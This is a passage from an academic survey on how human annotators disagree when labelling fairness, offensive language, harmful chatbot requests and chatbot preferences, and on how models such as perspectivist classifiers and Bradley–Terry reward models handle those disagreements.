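where *F* is the distribution of the harm or benefit *b*, *d* is the decisive factor, and *s* and *s*′ are any two values of the arbitrary one. Truong and colleagues wrote this for systems that generate text and images, whose effects are harder to pin down than a bail decision, but it also fits COMPAS. Race is the arbitrary factor for both sides. If the harm is getting a flag and the decisive factor is whether the person goes on to reoffend, the equation requires equal false positive and false negative rates, as ProPublica wanted. If the harm is getting a wrong label and the decisive factor is the label itself, it requires that flagged people be wrongly flagged equally often in both groups, which is Northpointe's predictive parity.

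Truong and colleagues say that their framework does not settle which factors are decisive. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes excluding any use that breaches minimum rights and then comparing the rest on several measures, but reports no data from applying this method. Either proposal would have made ProPublica and Northpointe state their assumptions before they calculated anything. ProPublica would have had to defend judging a score by later conduct that nobody could have known about when the court used it. Northpointe would have had to explain why a defendant who was flagged but never reoffended should care that the flag was equally reliable across racial groups.

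## Offensive language: methods that keep every judge's answer

In the COMPAS dispute, each side could write its standard as a formula. People who find an online comment offensive can seldom do that, yet websites have to decide about large numbers of such comments. Many use software that scores text for toxicity, a loose term for hateful, abusive and offensive language. Its developers usually recorded one answer per comment. Researchers came to doubt this practice in good part because, for toxic language, the answer depended so heavily on who was asked.

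### Beliefs behind the labels

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people in the United States rate the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts contained swearwords, and five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The other five expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, for example by asking why there is no white history month. The judges also filled in questionnaires about their politics and seven attitudes. One questionnaire measured what the researchers called racist beliefs, meaning resentment of minorities or denial that racial inequality exists.

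The table gives the correlation between each trait and a judge's average rating of offensiveness. A positive number means that judges with more of the trait tended to find the posts more offensive.

| Judge's trait | Prejudiced posts | Posts with swearwords |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | No clear link |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | +0.45 | No clear link |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | +0.17 |
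| Respect for tradition | −0.21 | +0.25 |
| Belief in "correct" English | −0.15 | +0.11 |

Conservatives found the prejudiced posts less offensive than liberals did and the swearing more offensive, so the two numbers in their row have opposite signs. A developer could not correct for this with a single number for each judge's sensitivity, because judges differ over which posts are worse.

The correlation of −0.51 is strong for a study of attitudes, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between judges. It is also partly built in, because some of the posts express the opinions that the questionnaire measures, and people rarely find their own opinions offensive. The results for African American English were weaker. Black and white judges did not differ in how offensive they found posts in that dialect. In a second study, however, 173 judges rated 571 posts, and the conservatives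 found the posts in dialect more offensive and more racist than the other judges did. Earlier research had found that software for detecting toxic language wrongly flagged African American English, and labels from such judges could be one reason.

Sap and colleagues also compared judges' ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial service that rates how toxic a text is. On the prejudiced posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of judges who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of judges who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues call this part a pilot study. Both correlations are low, so the service did not match either group's ratings very well.

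### From noise to variation

When judges label an item differently, developers have long either merged the labels, usually by majority vote, or discarded the item. Both methods treat disagreement as a defect in the data. In 2015, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty challenged this assumption in "Truth Is a Lie", questioning whether each item has one true label and arguing that judges often disagree because the item is ambiguous.

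In 2022 Plank proposed the term *human label variation* for differences in labels that remain even when judges do their best. She avoided "disagreement" because it implies that two views cannot both hold. Her term suits the boy with the umbrella, where two readings are plausible, but it fits offensive language less well. A judge who thinks a post is racist usually also thinks that anyone who denies this is wrong, and Gallie's contested concepts are disputed in the same way. Plank also noticed that most papers proposing ways to learn from variation still scored their models against the majority label, so they counted a model as wrong when it agreed with the minority.

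Federico Cabitza and colleagues named the new approach in 2023, when they called for a "perspectivist turn" towards keeping and modelling judges' differing labels. *Perspectivism* is hard to dispute as a claim about record-keeping, because the separate labels determine the majority label but can't be recovered from it. It is more controversial as a claim about what a model should predict.

### Five judges and one comment

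Suppose somebody writes "Who let this bloody woman near a microphone?" under a video of a football match. Ines, Jon and Kim label the comment offensive, and Lee and Max do not. Let *p* be the probability a model assigns to "offensive".

Training on the majority vote and training on the label distribution work as they did for the rent increase. The majority vote pushes *p* towards 1. The label distribution gives the loss −(0.6 ln *p* + 0.4 ln(1 − *p*)), which pushes *p* towards 0.6.

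A developer could instead treat the five labels as five separate training examples, without identifying the judges. The losses then add up to −(3 ln *p* + 2 ln(1 − *p*)), which is five times the loss for the label distribution and is also smallest at 0.6. So to preserve the judges' separate views, the developer has to train the model with information about who gave each label, as well as keep every label.

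One way to do this is to give the model a *separate output for each judge*. A shared part of the model turns the comment into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a small additional part for each judge turns those numbers into that judge's probability, *p*<sub>j</sub>. The loss adds up over the judges who labelled the comment:

−Σ<sub>j</sub> [*y*<sub>j</sub> ln *p*<sub>j</sub> + (1 − *y*<sub>j</sub>) ln(1 − *p*<sub>j</sub>)],

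where *y*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if judge *j* said "offensive" and 0 otherwise. Suppose the outputs are 0.9 for Ines, 0.7 for Jon, 0.8 for Kim, 0.4 for Lee and 0.2 for Max. They average 0.6, the same as the label distribution, but the loss per judge is 0.28, compared with 0.67 for a model that outputs 0.6 for everybody.

Each separate output learns from only one person's labels, which works badly when thousands of people label a few comments each. The alternative is to give each judge a *learned vector*, a short list of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the model. The loss is the same, but a single shared formula combines the comment's numbers with the judge's.

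In a toy version, a comment has two numbers, one for how much it belittles women and one for how much swearing it contains. Each judge also has two, for how much that judge minds each. The model multiplies the matching numbers, adds the products, subtracts 2 and converts the result *z* to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). The football comment is (2, 1), Kim's numbers are (1.5, 0.5) and Lee's are (0.3, 1). Kim's result is 1.5, a probability of 0.82, and Lee's is −0.4, a probability of 0.40. For a comment that contains only swearing, (0, 3), Kim's probability falls to 0.38 and Lee's rises to 0.73. The two judges swap places, much like the liberals and conservatives in the study by Sap and colleagues. In a real model nobody chooses what the numbers stand for, and they may not match anything that has a name.

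| Training target | Model's probability of "offensive" | Verdicts it predicts correctly | Manhattan distance from the 60/40 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.99 | 3 of 5 | 0.78 |
| Label distribution | 0.60 | 3 of 5 | 0 |
| Output or vector for each judge | 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | 5 of 5 | 0 (average of 0.6) |

Xu and Jurgens report that the most successful models use what they call *partial pooling*, in which other judges' labels help predict each judge's answers. If Max has labelled only three comments, the model at first treats him much like everyone else, and does so less as he labels more. It can therefore make sensible guesses about people with few labels, but it also treats an unusual person as ordinary until it has enough evidence to the contrary.

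The table shows what each method could achieve in principle. *What Majority Labels Hide* compares the methods on 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect labelled each comment as sexist or not. The fine-tuned models predicted the majority verdict almost equally well with every method. The average Manhattan distance between the models' predictions and the judges' split fell only a little, from 0.51 with majority labels to 0.49 with label distributions and 0.47 with an output for each judge.

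Training on label distributions mostly brought the models closer to the judges on comments the judges disagreed about, and took them further away on comments the judges agreed about. That would happen if the models had merely become less confident about everything. The researchers also tested directly whether the models were less certain about contested comments than unanimous ones. Given one of each, the best model was less certain about the contested comment 67 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and a simple program that only looks at which words occur scored about 60 percent. A website could not rely on these models to find contested comments to send to human moderators.

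### Choosing whose votes count

A model that can predict individual verdicts can also predict the verdict of any group. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues used this idea in 2022 in a method called *jury learning*. The user specifies a jury, for example by its mix of men and women. The system predicts how each juror would vote and derives its decision from those votes. It predicts each vote from the text of the comment, a learned vector for the judge, and information about the judge's demographic group.

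Suppose the model predicts that 80 percent of the women among its judges and 30 percent of the men would call the football comment offensive. A jury of six women and six men would cast 6.6 votes for "offensive" on average, a narrow majority. But if three-quarters of the site's users are men, its owner might prefer a jury of three women and nine men. That jury would cast only 5.1 votes for "offensive" on average, so the comment would stay up, although neither the data nor the model has changed.

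Collecting more labels won't settle which jury the owner should choose, because the question is who ought to have a say. A jury that mirrors the readership treats users equally, but it may include few women because comments like this one keep them off the site. A jury of women gives the decision to the people the comment belittles, but the comment's author could object that he has a stake in it too. Sap and colleagues favour shifting power to the people abuse targets. An owner who believed everyone's sense of offence should count equally would choose differently.

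Developers who take a majority vote also choose a jury, often without meaning to. The jury is whoever signed up for the work. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, 85 percent of the judges were white and 59 percent were liberal, even though the researchers screened applicants for diversity. Some makers of hate speech datasets have deliberately picked judges with liberal views. Jury learning makes this choice explicit and lets people dispute it.

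The method is weaker when users must rely on demographic groups as a proxy for opinions. Three women on a jury may disagree with one another, even if the user added them expecting a particular point of view. Xu and Jurgens warn that when a model has few labels from a group, its predictions for that group may reflect stereotypes.

### A competition in predicting disagreement

Research groups can compare these methods in a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements. The 2023 edition covered misogyny, hate speech and offensiveness. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference between sentences, so its results bear on offensive language only indirectly. The fifteen teams predicted the label distribution for each item in Task A and each judge's own label in Task B.

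Earlier editions had scored predicted distributions with cross-entropy, the same formula as the training loss above, which can penalise equal errors very differently. If 90 percent of judges call a comment offensive, a model that outputs 0.8 scores 0.36, while one that outputs 1.0 gets an infinite penalty, although each is off by ten percentage points. The organisers replaced cross-entropy with the Manhattan distance, which is 0.2 in both cases.

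The Manhattan distance ignores the order of the labels on a graded scale. If every judge rates a remark 2 out of 6 for sarcasm, a model that predicts all 3s is closer than one that predicts all 6s, but the Manhattan distance is 2 for both. For scales, the organisers used the *Wasserstein distance*, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. It is 1 for the first model and 4 for the second.

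For individual judges, the score on yes-or-no labels was the *error rate*, the share of judges whose label the model got wrong. A model that predicts "offensive" for all five judges of the football comment scores 0.4. On graded scales, the score was the average gap between the predicted and actual ratings, divided by the length of the scale. Lower scores are better on every measure.

The baseline in the next table always gives the most frequent answer in the training data. The measures differ between datasets, so scores are comparable only within the same row and task.

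| What judges rated | Judges in total | Task A: best team | Task A: baseline | Task B: best team | Task B: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, from 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrase, from −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Whether a sentence follows | 4 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The overall winner was Opt-ICL, a large language model that Taylor Sorensen and Yejin Choi trained first on more than 40 datasets with frequent disagreement and then on each of the competition's datasets. To predict a judge's verdict on a new item, they showed the model as many of that judge's earlier verdicts as would fit in its input. The top three teams all calculated the label distribution from predictions for individual judges, so modelling judges individually was also the best way to predict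 the distribution.

The teams did best on the two datasets where the same four people had labelled every item and explained each label in writing. Most of the leading systems on those datasets used the explanations. If that included explanations for the test items, they may have revealed some of the verdicts. The irony data look more like ordinary labelling of online comments, with hundreds of judges and about five labels per item. On that dataset, the best system got 28.9 percent of individual verdicts wrong, compared with 31.6 percent for always predicting the most common label. No other team did significantly better than that baseline.

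Leonardelli and colleagues point out that every judge in the test had also appeared in the training data. So the competition did not test whether a model can predict the verdicts of someone new, an ability that a website with millions of users would need.

### The judges whom models predict worst

Perspectivists keep separate labels largely to serve people whom a majority vote overrules. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the methods serve those people. The study ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, including the ratings collected by Sap and colleagues and several collections of hate speech. It gave each judge a disagreement score, which for a single item is the share of the other judges who gave a different label. For the football comment, the score is 0.5 for Ines, Jon and Kim, who each differ from two of the other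 four, and 0.75 for Lee and Max, who each differ from three. A judge's overall score is the average over all items.

The algorithms generally predicted a judge's answers less accurately the more that judge disagreed with the others. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement raised the normalised squared error by 0.025. If the labels and predictions were all yes or no, that would mean 2.5 more wrong predictions per hundred. The effect was modest, but it remained when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms.

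Lowmanstone and colleagues conclude that existing algorithms tend to be biased towards people with popular opinions. Partial pooling is a plausible cause, since it moves the estimate for each judge towards the group average. But careless judges also disagree with others, and they are hard to predict because their answers have no pattern. Without repeated labels, the study could not separate careless judges from people with steady but unpopular views, or determine how much of the extra error falls on each group.

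The researchers also expected the algorithms to do better on judges who had supplied more labels, but found no significant link. This is compatible with the competition, where seeing a judge's earlier verdicts helped Opt-ICL a great deal. A model can predict Lee better with his past verdicts than without them, and still predict him worse than Ines, who has given fewer verdicts but usually sides with the majority.

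Demographic information would be a less expensive substitute for a judge's past verdicts, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Opt-ICL gained almost nothing from it. Another team found that nationality and ethnicity helped its smaller model, and a third team's system benefited mainly on the datasets with few judges. Xu and Jurgens also cite mixed evidence, including a finding that models trained with demographic data seem to rely more on signals about particular individuals than on general patterns in those individuals' demographic groups.

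The ratings of prejudiced posts suggest why. Black judges found those posts somewhat more offensive than white judges did, averaging 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. That difference corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.10 between race and rating, compared with 0.51 in absolute value for racist beliefs. Beliefs therefore predict a person's ratings of such posts much better than race does, but few websites could reasonably ask their users to fill in a questionnaire about racist beliefs.

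### Is the task badly specified?

These methods would be misplaced if judges disagreed mainly because developers had asked them a poor question. Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021), in *Interrater Disagreement Resolution*, defend roughly that view. They hold that disagreement is a sign of poor task design or description, except where researchers want to elicit different viewpoints. They think developers who want to use labels as ground truth should aim for perfect agreement, a kappa of 1.

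The proposed procedure has six steps. Researchers define the question, write guidelines, and make sure all the judges understand the key concepts the same way. The judges label the items separately, compare their answers, and trace each disagreement to its source. If a guideline is unclear, everyone goes back and rewrites it. If a judge was inconsistent or made a mistake, that judge corrects the label. When judges interpret a passage differently, each gives reasons and tries to persuade the others.

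In one trial, scholars marked passages by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine for their relevance to his views on knowledge, and their agreement rose from a kappa of about 0.65 to 1. In another, judges assessed the methods of articles on the history of philosophy. They resolved every disagreement and traced 62 percent to inconsistent labelling, 21 percent to unclear instructions and none to conflicting interpretations. Oortwijn and colleagues also object to discarding disputed items, because the flawed guidelines that caused the disputes may also have affected the labels judges agreed on.

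The Arabic comments are a good test of how far this diagnosis extends to offensive language. The judges had guidelines that described eight types of sexism with examples, and each judge got at least 95 percent of the hidden clear-cut items right. When a comment reappeared in a later batch, they repeated their earlier label 93.4 percent of the time on average. If all three judges in a group shared one view and differed only through random errors, at a rate that would produce this much self-contradiction, they would split on about 10 percent of comments. They actually split on 34.1 percent. Two Moroccan judges who labeled the same comments called 33 percent and 55 percent of them sexist.

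The estimate is rough because only 96 comments were repeated, but carelessness explains well under half of the splits. The judges seem to have had fairly steady but different standards. Oortwijn and colleagues could fairly reply that these judges labelled comments in online surveys and did not discuss their disagreements. Discussion might have produced a shared rule for cases such as religious advice about how women should dress.

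But the judges would then apply the rule's conception of sexism instead of their own. Scholars who agree on what counts as evidence about Quine's views lose little by using a shared definition, because they only need it for their project. A judge who agrees to apply somebody else's definition of sexism may still think the definition is wrong.

### One standard or many

Whether to settle on a rule depends on what the labels are for. Röttger and colleagues found that judges agreed much more often with detailed guidelines than without them. They distinguish *descriptive* labelling, which records judges' own views, from *prescriptive* labelling, which has every judge apply the same standard, and they want developers to choose according to how they will use the data. A website that removes comments under a published rule needs prescriptive labels, since users can reasonably expect that whether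 the football comment stays up does not depend on whether Kim or Lee is on duty. A researcher who wants to know which comments drive women away from the site needs descriptive ones. Oortwijn and colleagues' exception for tasks that elicit viewpoints supports the same distinction.

This removes much of the apparent conflict between perspectivists and their critics, but a website that wants one standard still has to choose it. Descriptive labels can inform that choice by showing that a draft rule would remove posts in African American English that few people find offensive, or leave up posts that most Black users find racist. The people who write the rule must still decide how much weight to give each group's reaction.

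### Predicting a view and endorsing it

Suppose Max scores high on racist beliefs and rates the prejudiced posts as harmless. A good model of Max will predict those ratings, but its accuracy is no reason to let his ratings help decide which posts stay up. Perspectivists sometimes write as if a model treats people fairly once it represents all their views. Xu and Jurgens complain that most fairness evaluations in this field only report gaps between groups, without specifying which outcomes would count as fair.

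A perspectivist can accept this and still defend the method. A majority vote has the same problem, since most judges can be prejudiced too, and separate labels at least let developers discover that a verdict depends on people like Max. A developer who then wants to discount his verdicts is aiming for the best-justified use of the word, and has to defend that standard however the judges are modelled.

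Gallie's supporters could likewise change sides for respectable or sinister reasons, and he could tell which only because he knew why they had switched. A label of "not offensive" might come from prejudice, from a principled belief in free speech or from a different reading of the comment, and a model of the judge's verdicts may treat all three alike. Sap and colleagues prefer systems that explain what a post implies about a group of people to systems that output a toxicity score. Such a system might explain that the football comment implies women do not belong in sports commentary. Lee could accept that reading and change his verdict, or reply that the writer was complaining about one bad commentator, and a moderator could then weigh his reason.

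## Harmful requests to chatbots: measuring where judgments of harm diverge

Chatbot developers have to decide which requests their software should refuse. A common safeguard is a filter, a model trained to sort requests into harmful and harmless. The datasets used to train and test filters lean towards clear-cut cases, such as graphic violence and plainly innocent questions, so a filter can score well without being tested on any request whose harmfulness people dispute. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset that consists mostly of disputed requests.

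### Requests written to divide people

Li and colleagues took 5,692 requests from an existing safety test and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite each one at 11 levels of harm, from 0.0 (completely benign) to 1.0 (unambiguously harmful). In an example they gave the model to imitate, the request at the lowest level asks how a common type of lock works, the one at the middle level asks about opening a simple lock with household items, and the one at the highest level asks how to pick a house lock quickly without leaving evidence.

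This produced 62,612 requests, and a search program picked 150 of them to match quotas. The quotas spread the requests evenly across many kinds of harm but put 84 percent of them in the five middle levels, 0.3 to 0.7, compared with 45 percent under an even spread. The lowest and highest levels each got 1 percent, or one or two requests.

Oversampling the middle saves effort, because a hundred people asked about an obvious crime will mostly give the same answer. But it also prevents the study from showing how often people disagree about the requests that chatbots actually receive. Three other collections have much the same limit. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) collected ratings of online comments from people in 21 countries. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into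 an unsafe answer. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) used pictures that image generators made from written prompts.

| Study | Items | How the researchers chose them | Judges | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 150 chatbot requests | Mostly from the middle levels of harm | 100 | 100 |
| Davani and colleagues | 4,554 comments | Half because they were likely to divide people, the rest for moral content or mentions of social groups | 4,309 | At least 24 |
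| Aroyo and colleagues | 350 conversations | Attempts to provoke the chatbot, half of them already labelled unsafe | 104 | 104 |
| Rastogi and colleagues | 1,000 prompts with pictures | Those that had split earlier raters most evenly came first | 637 | About 32 |

### Agreement at both ends of the scale

In the study of chatbot requests, each of 100 paid judges in the United States rated all 150 requests for harm from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle defined 0, and a request for help with trafficking children defined 100. The researchers asked judges to imagine that the assistant gave a helpful and accurate answer, and to use their own values for the scores in between. As a check, the researchers mixed in three plainly harmful requests, including one about which skyscrapers would be easy to destroy with a car bomb, and three harmless ones, including one about adapting a résumé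 to a job. The harmful requests averaged 92 and the harmless ones 7.

Ratings of the 150 requests varied most at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One of the most divisive requests was about which objects the academic literature most often records in self-harm incidents. In the crime rankings, people similarly agreed about core cases and disagreed towards the periphery, but for harm they agreed at both ends of the scale and disagreed in between.

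Some of this pattern comes from the study's design. On a scale with fixed ends, ratings that average 92 have a standard deviation of at most 27, while ratings that average 50 can have one as high as 50. DeepSeek's instructions also let it raise a request's level by making it likely to seem morally wrong to a larger share of the public. A request at level 0.5 was therefore written partly so that many people would condemn it and many would not.

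The levels of harm DeepSeek expected correlated with the judges' ratings at 0.59, so a model can roughly predict how harmful people will find a request and which range of requests will divide them. Delphi, which gave a single verdict on everything, did not use such predictions.

The line between safe and unsafe also depends on who draws it. In the study by Aroyo and colleagues, judges answered 16 detailed questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" counted as a verdict of "unsafe". Specialists who write a company's safety guidelines labelled the same conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of the judges on 34 percent of them. In 30 percent of the conversations the specialists chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", and in 4 percent it was the other way round. Majority voting probably accounts for some of this, since a conversation that 45 percent of the judges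 found unsafe counts as safe. The specialists may also have applied a policy that the other judges did not share.

Experts do not always agree either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI answers about mental health. Differences between the answers accounted for only 16 percent of the variance in a single expert's ratings of how likely harm was, and 19 percent for how severe it would be. Averaging the three experts' ratings raised these figures to 37 and 41 percent. Reaching 80 percent for likelihood would take about 21 experts in total, if the others rated like these three. Like kappa, though, these figures depend on the mix of items, so answers that were all about equally risky would produce low values even from careful experts.

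### How much belongs to the request and how much to the judge

Variance is the average squared distance of the ratings from their overall mean, and researchers can divide it among its sources. Suppose one judge rates two requests 20 and 60, and another rates them 40 and 80. Both judges rate the second request 40 points higher than the first, and the second judge is 20 points more severe on each request. The difference between the requests accounts for 80 percent of the variance, and the difference in the judges' severity accounts for the rest. If the second judge gives 80 and 40 instead, severity still accounts for 20 percent, but the two requests have the same average, so the difference between them accounts for none of the variance. The remaining 80 percent comes from the judges' opposite reactions to the requests.

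Li and colleagues used other models to tag each request with the kinds of harmful action, harmful effect and human value it involved. These tags explained 27 percent of the variance in ratings. Child harm, self-harm and crime were associated with higher ratings, and psychological or social harm with lower ones. Features taken from a language model's internal representation of the text explained 39 percent, which the researchers treat as about the most that such a simple model could explain from the request alone.

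The judges' traits explained much less. Their age, politics, education and similar characteristics, along with measures of their moral values, empathy and familiarity with AI, explained 2 percent of the variance. Including interactions between traits raised this to 7 percent. For example, political differences were larger among people with more experience of online abuse. Judges who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ratings.

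A judge's traits are the same for every request, so by themselves they can explain only how severely the judge rates requests in general. Li and colleagues therefore also tested whether traits changed the weight of particular features, for example whether liberals gave child harm more weight than conservatives did. They found several such effects, all very small. Since every judge rated every request, the shares of variance explained by requests and judges don't overlap, so together the 39 and 7 percent leave more than half unexplained. The rest must come from differences in severity that the questionnaires missed, from judges' reactions to particular requests, or from inconsistency.

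### Differences within a country

Davani and colleagues' study of online comments suggests that people can differ greatly in how severely they judge. The study found that 39.5 percent of the variance in ratings of offensiveness was between individuals, 2.9 percent between countries and 0.7 percent between world regions. Its statistical model gives each person one general level across all the comments, so the 39.5 percent mainly measures differences in severity.

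The average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 0.80 in Oceania, with standard deviations of 1.48 and 1.19 within those regions. Ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions because the sample was large enough to detect small differences. All the comments were in English and all the participants reported reading it well, so they may have been more alike than people in their countries generally are. Even so, a filter tuned to the average Brazilian or German would poorly predict what a particular Brazilian or German finds offensive.

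Severity ratings may partly reflect how people use the scale. One person might reserve "extremely offensive" for threats while another uses it for any insult, though both feel much the same about each comment. To test this, Davani and colleagues gave half the participants a definition of "extremely offensive". Regional differences shrank somewhat but remained significant.

Moral values explained a little of the rest. A questionnaire scored participants from 1 to 5 on Care, a concern for sparing others emotional and physical harm. Participants who scored a point above their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The country's average score had no clear effect, so here too the score helped explain differences between people in the same country.

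Rastogi and colleagues tested more thoroughly for group differences in ratings of images, recruiting equal numbers of judges from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. The probability that a woman's rating was higher than a man's was 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black and white judges and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest generations. Chance-corrected agreement across all judges was 0.24. The most cohesive group, young Black judges, agreed with one another 1.38 times as much as with outsiders. If their agreement with outsiders was also around 0.24, their agreement with one another would be only about 0.33.

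The same judges also estimated how harmful other people would find each picture. The gap between women and men was 0.52 on these estimates, compared with 0.55 on their own reactions, and the gap between Black and white judges was 0.53, compared with 0.57. People from different groups agreed a little more about how others would react than about their own reactions. This is weak evidence for Gallie's condition V, under which the parties to a dispute know something of their rivals' standards.

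### Predicting a judge's next rating

If judges differ in regular ways, a model that has seen some of a judge's ratings should predict that judge's other ratings better. Li and colleagues used 100 of the requests as examples and tested models on the other 50. The table gives the average gap between predictions and individual judges' ratings on the 100-point scale.

| Model | What it had seen of the judges' ratings | Average error |
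|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Nothing | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | Nothing | 26.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | The average ratings of 100 requests | 25.4 |
| GPT-5 | The average ratings of 100 requests | 25.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | A written profile of the judge's values, based on 100 ratings | 23.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | The judge's own ratings of 100 requests | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | The judge's own ratings of 100 requests | 19.5 |

The average ratings hardly helped, probably because GPT-4.1 could already predict how a typical person would react. The judge's own ratings reduced GPT-5's error by about a quarter. If the judges had all shared one view and differed only by chance, a judge's own ratings would have been no more useful than the averages. So at least some of the disagreement is consistent enough for a model to learn.

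Much of what the model learned may have been how severely each judge rates. A hundred ratings are enough to identify a judge who scores everything 15 points above the rest, and a model can adjust for this without knowing what that judge regards as harmful. Li and colleagues do not report how well the average ratings would predict each judge's ratings if shifted up or down for that judge, which would measure this effect directly.

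A smaller experiment suggests that the models learned something more specific than each judge's severity. With 10 or 20 examples of a judge's ratings, predictions were better when the examples resembled the request being tested than when the researchers chose them at random. If severity were all that mattered, unrelated examples should have worked about as well. The advantage disappeared by 50 examples. The collection has 150 ratings for each judge, so it would also suit Higashi's test for reversed weights.

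The written profiles test whether a judge's view can be put into words. GPT-4.1 read a judge's 100 ratings, listed the values and beliefs that seemed to explain them, and then predicted new ratings from the list. The lists improved predictions less than half as much as the ratings themselves did. A list of values is close to what philosophers call a conception, and either these lists were poor or some of what guided the judges' ratings was hard to state. The lists may have been too broad, since the instructions asked for general values that would apply beyond the requests shown.

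A judge's demographic group was a weak substitute for information about that judge. When Rastogi and colleagues told a small model to rate images as a member of a given group would, the correlation with that group's actual ratings rose from 0.02 to 0.23. Adding examples left the average correlation at 0.23. This model was much weaker than GPT-5 and did a different task, so the two studies aren't directly comparable.

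### Would the judges repeat themselves?

After seeing 100 of a judge's ratings, GPT-5 was still wrong by almost 20 points on average, no better than the older GPT-4.1. The remaining error could have come from the judges rather than from the models' lack of skill, but Li and colleagues could not tell because they collected only one rating of each of the 150 requests from each judge.

For inconsistency to explain an error of 19.5 points, judges who saw the same request twice would have to change their ratings by nearly 28 points on average. This assumes that each judge has a settled rating for every request and gives ratings that vary randomly around it, following a bell curve. Even a model that knew the settled ratings exactly would then have an average error equal to the average gap between two ratings of one request by the same judge, divided by √2. A 28-point change seems a lot for people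 who placed the six check requests so firmly, though people are most likely to waver on borderline requests. If the average gap turned out to be 14 points, the error could in principle fall to about 10.

The missing measurement is a second rating from the same judges. It is cheap to collect, and both *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) and *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) recommend it. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* notes that judges' understanding of a label can change as they work, so the repeats would need some care. Someone who has read a hundred unpleasant requests may rate the next one differently than they would have at the start.

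Without repeats, researchers have to guess which judges are careless. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their original 123 judges, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Most of them were probably not trying, but a judge who sincerely saw no harm in any of the conversations would have looked the same. The researchers acknowledge that they need better ways to tell sincere disagreement from error. Keeping everyone's labels is risky too, because methods designed to preserve disagreement can also preserve mistakes and deliberate sabotage, as *NUTMEG* (2025) points out.

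### Who is asking?

Even perfectly consistent judges might disagree because they had to imagine the missing context, as readers of the bare phrase "Punching someone" do. One judge who reads the question about self-harm may picture a psychology student asking it, while another pictures a teenager in danger.

Adding a fact about the writer might not settle the disagreement, because people can lie to a chatbot. If the writer claimed to be a nurse preparing a training course, some judges might still worry about a teenager pretending to be a nurse. They would have to decide how much to inconvenience honest nurses to protect that teenager. Two judges could agree on how many of the askers were lying and still give different answers.

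## Chatbot preferences: what a single score makes of divided raters

A filter decides which requests a chatbot refuses. To teach the chatbot what to write when it answers, developers show a judge two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. A judge may prefer an answer for its accuracy, length, tone or moral outlook, but the developers usually record only the choice. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and used preferences as a stand-in.

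### One score for every judge

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = e<sup>*r*<sub>A</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*r*<sub>A</sub></sup> + e<sup>*r*<sub>B</sub></sup>).

Equal scores give each answer a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for the judge, so if 40 percent of judges choose B, it gives every judge a 40 percent chance of choosing B, even if 40 percent always choose B and the rest never do.

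*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out how this affects pooled choices from judges who differ in ways the model has no data on. Suppose the tenant of twenty years asks a chatbot whether the rent increase is unfair. Answer A says it is, answer B sets out both sides, and answer C says the increase is fair. Sixty percent of judges rank A over B over C, and 40 percent rank B over C over A. The table gives the share of judges who prefer each answer to each of the others, and the scores that Bradley–Terry training would produce if judges compared every pair equally often.

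| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Summed win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the increase is unfair | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| B: both sides | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| C: the increase is fair | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 | −1.24 |

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to each rival. The scores also imply that 58 percent of judges prefer B to A, when only 40 percent do.

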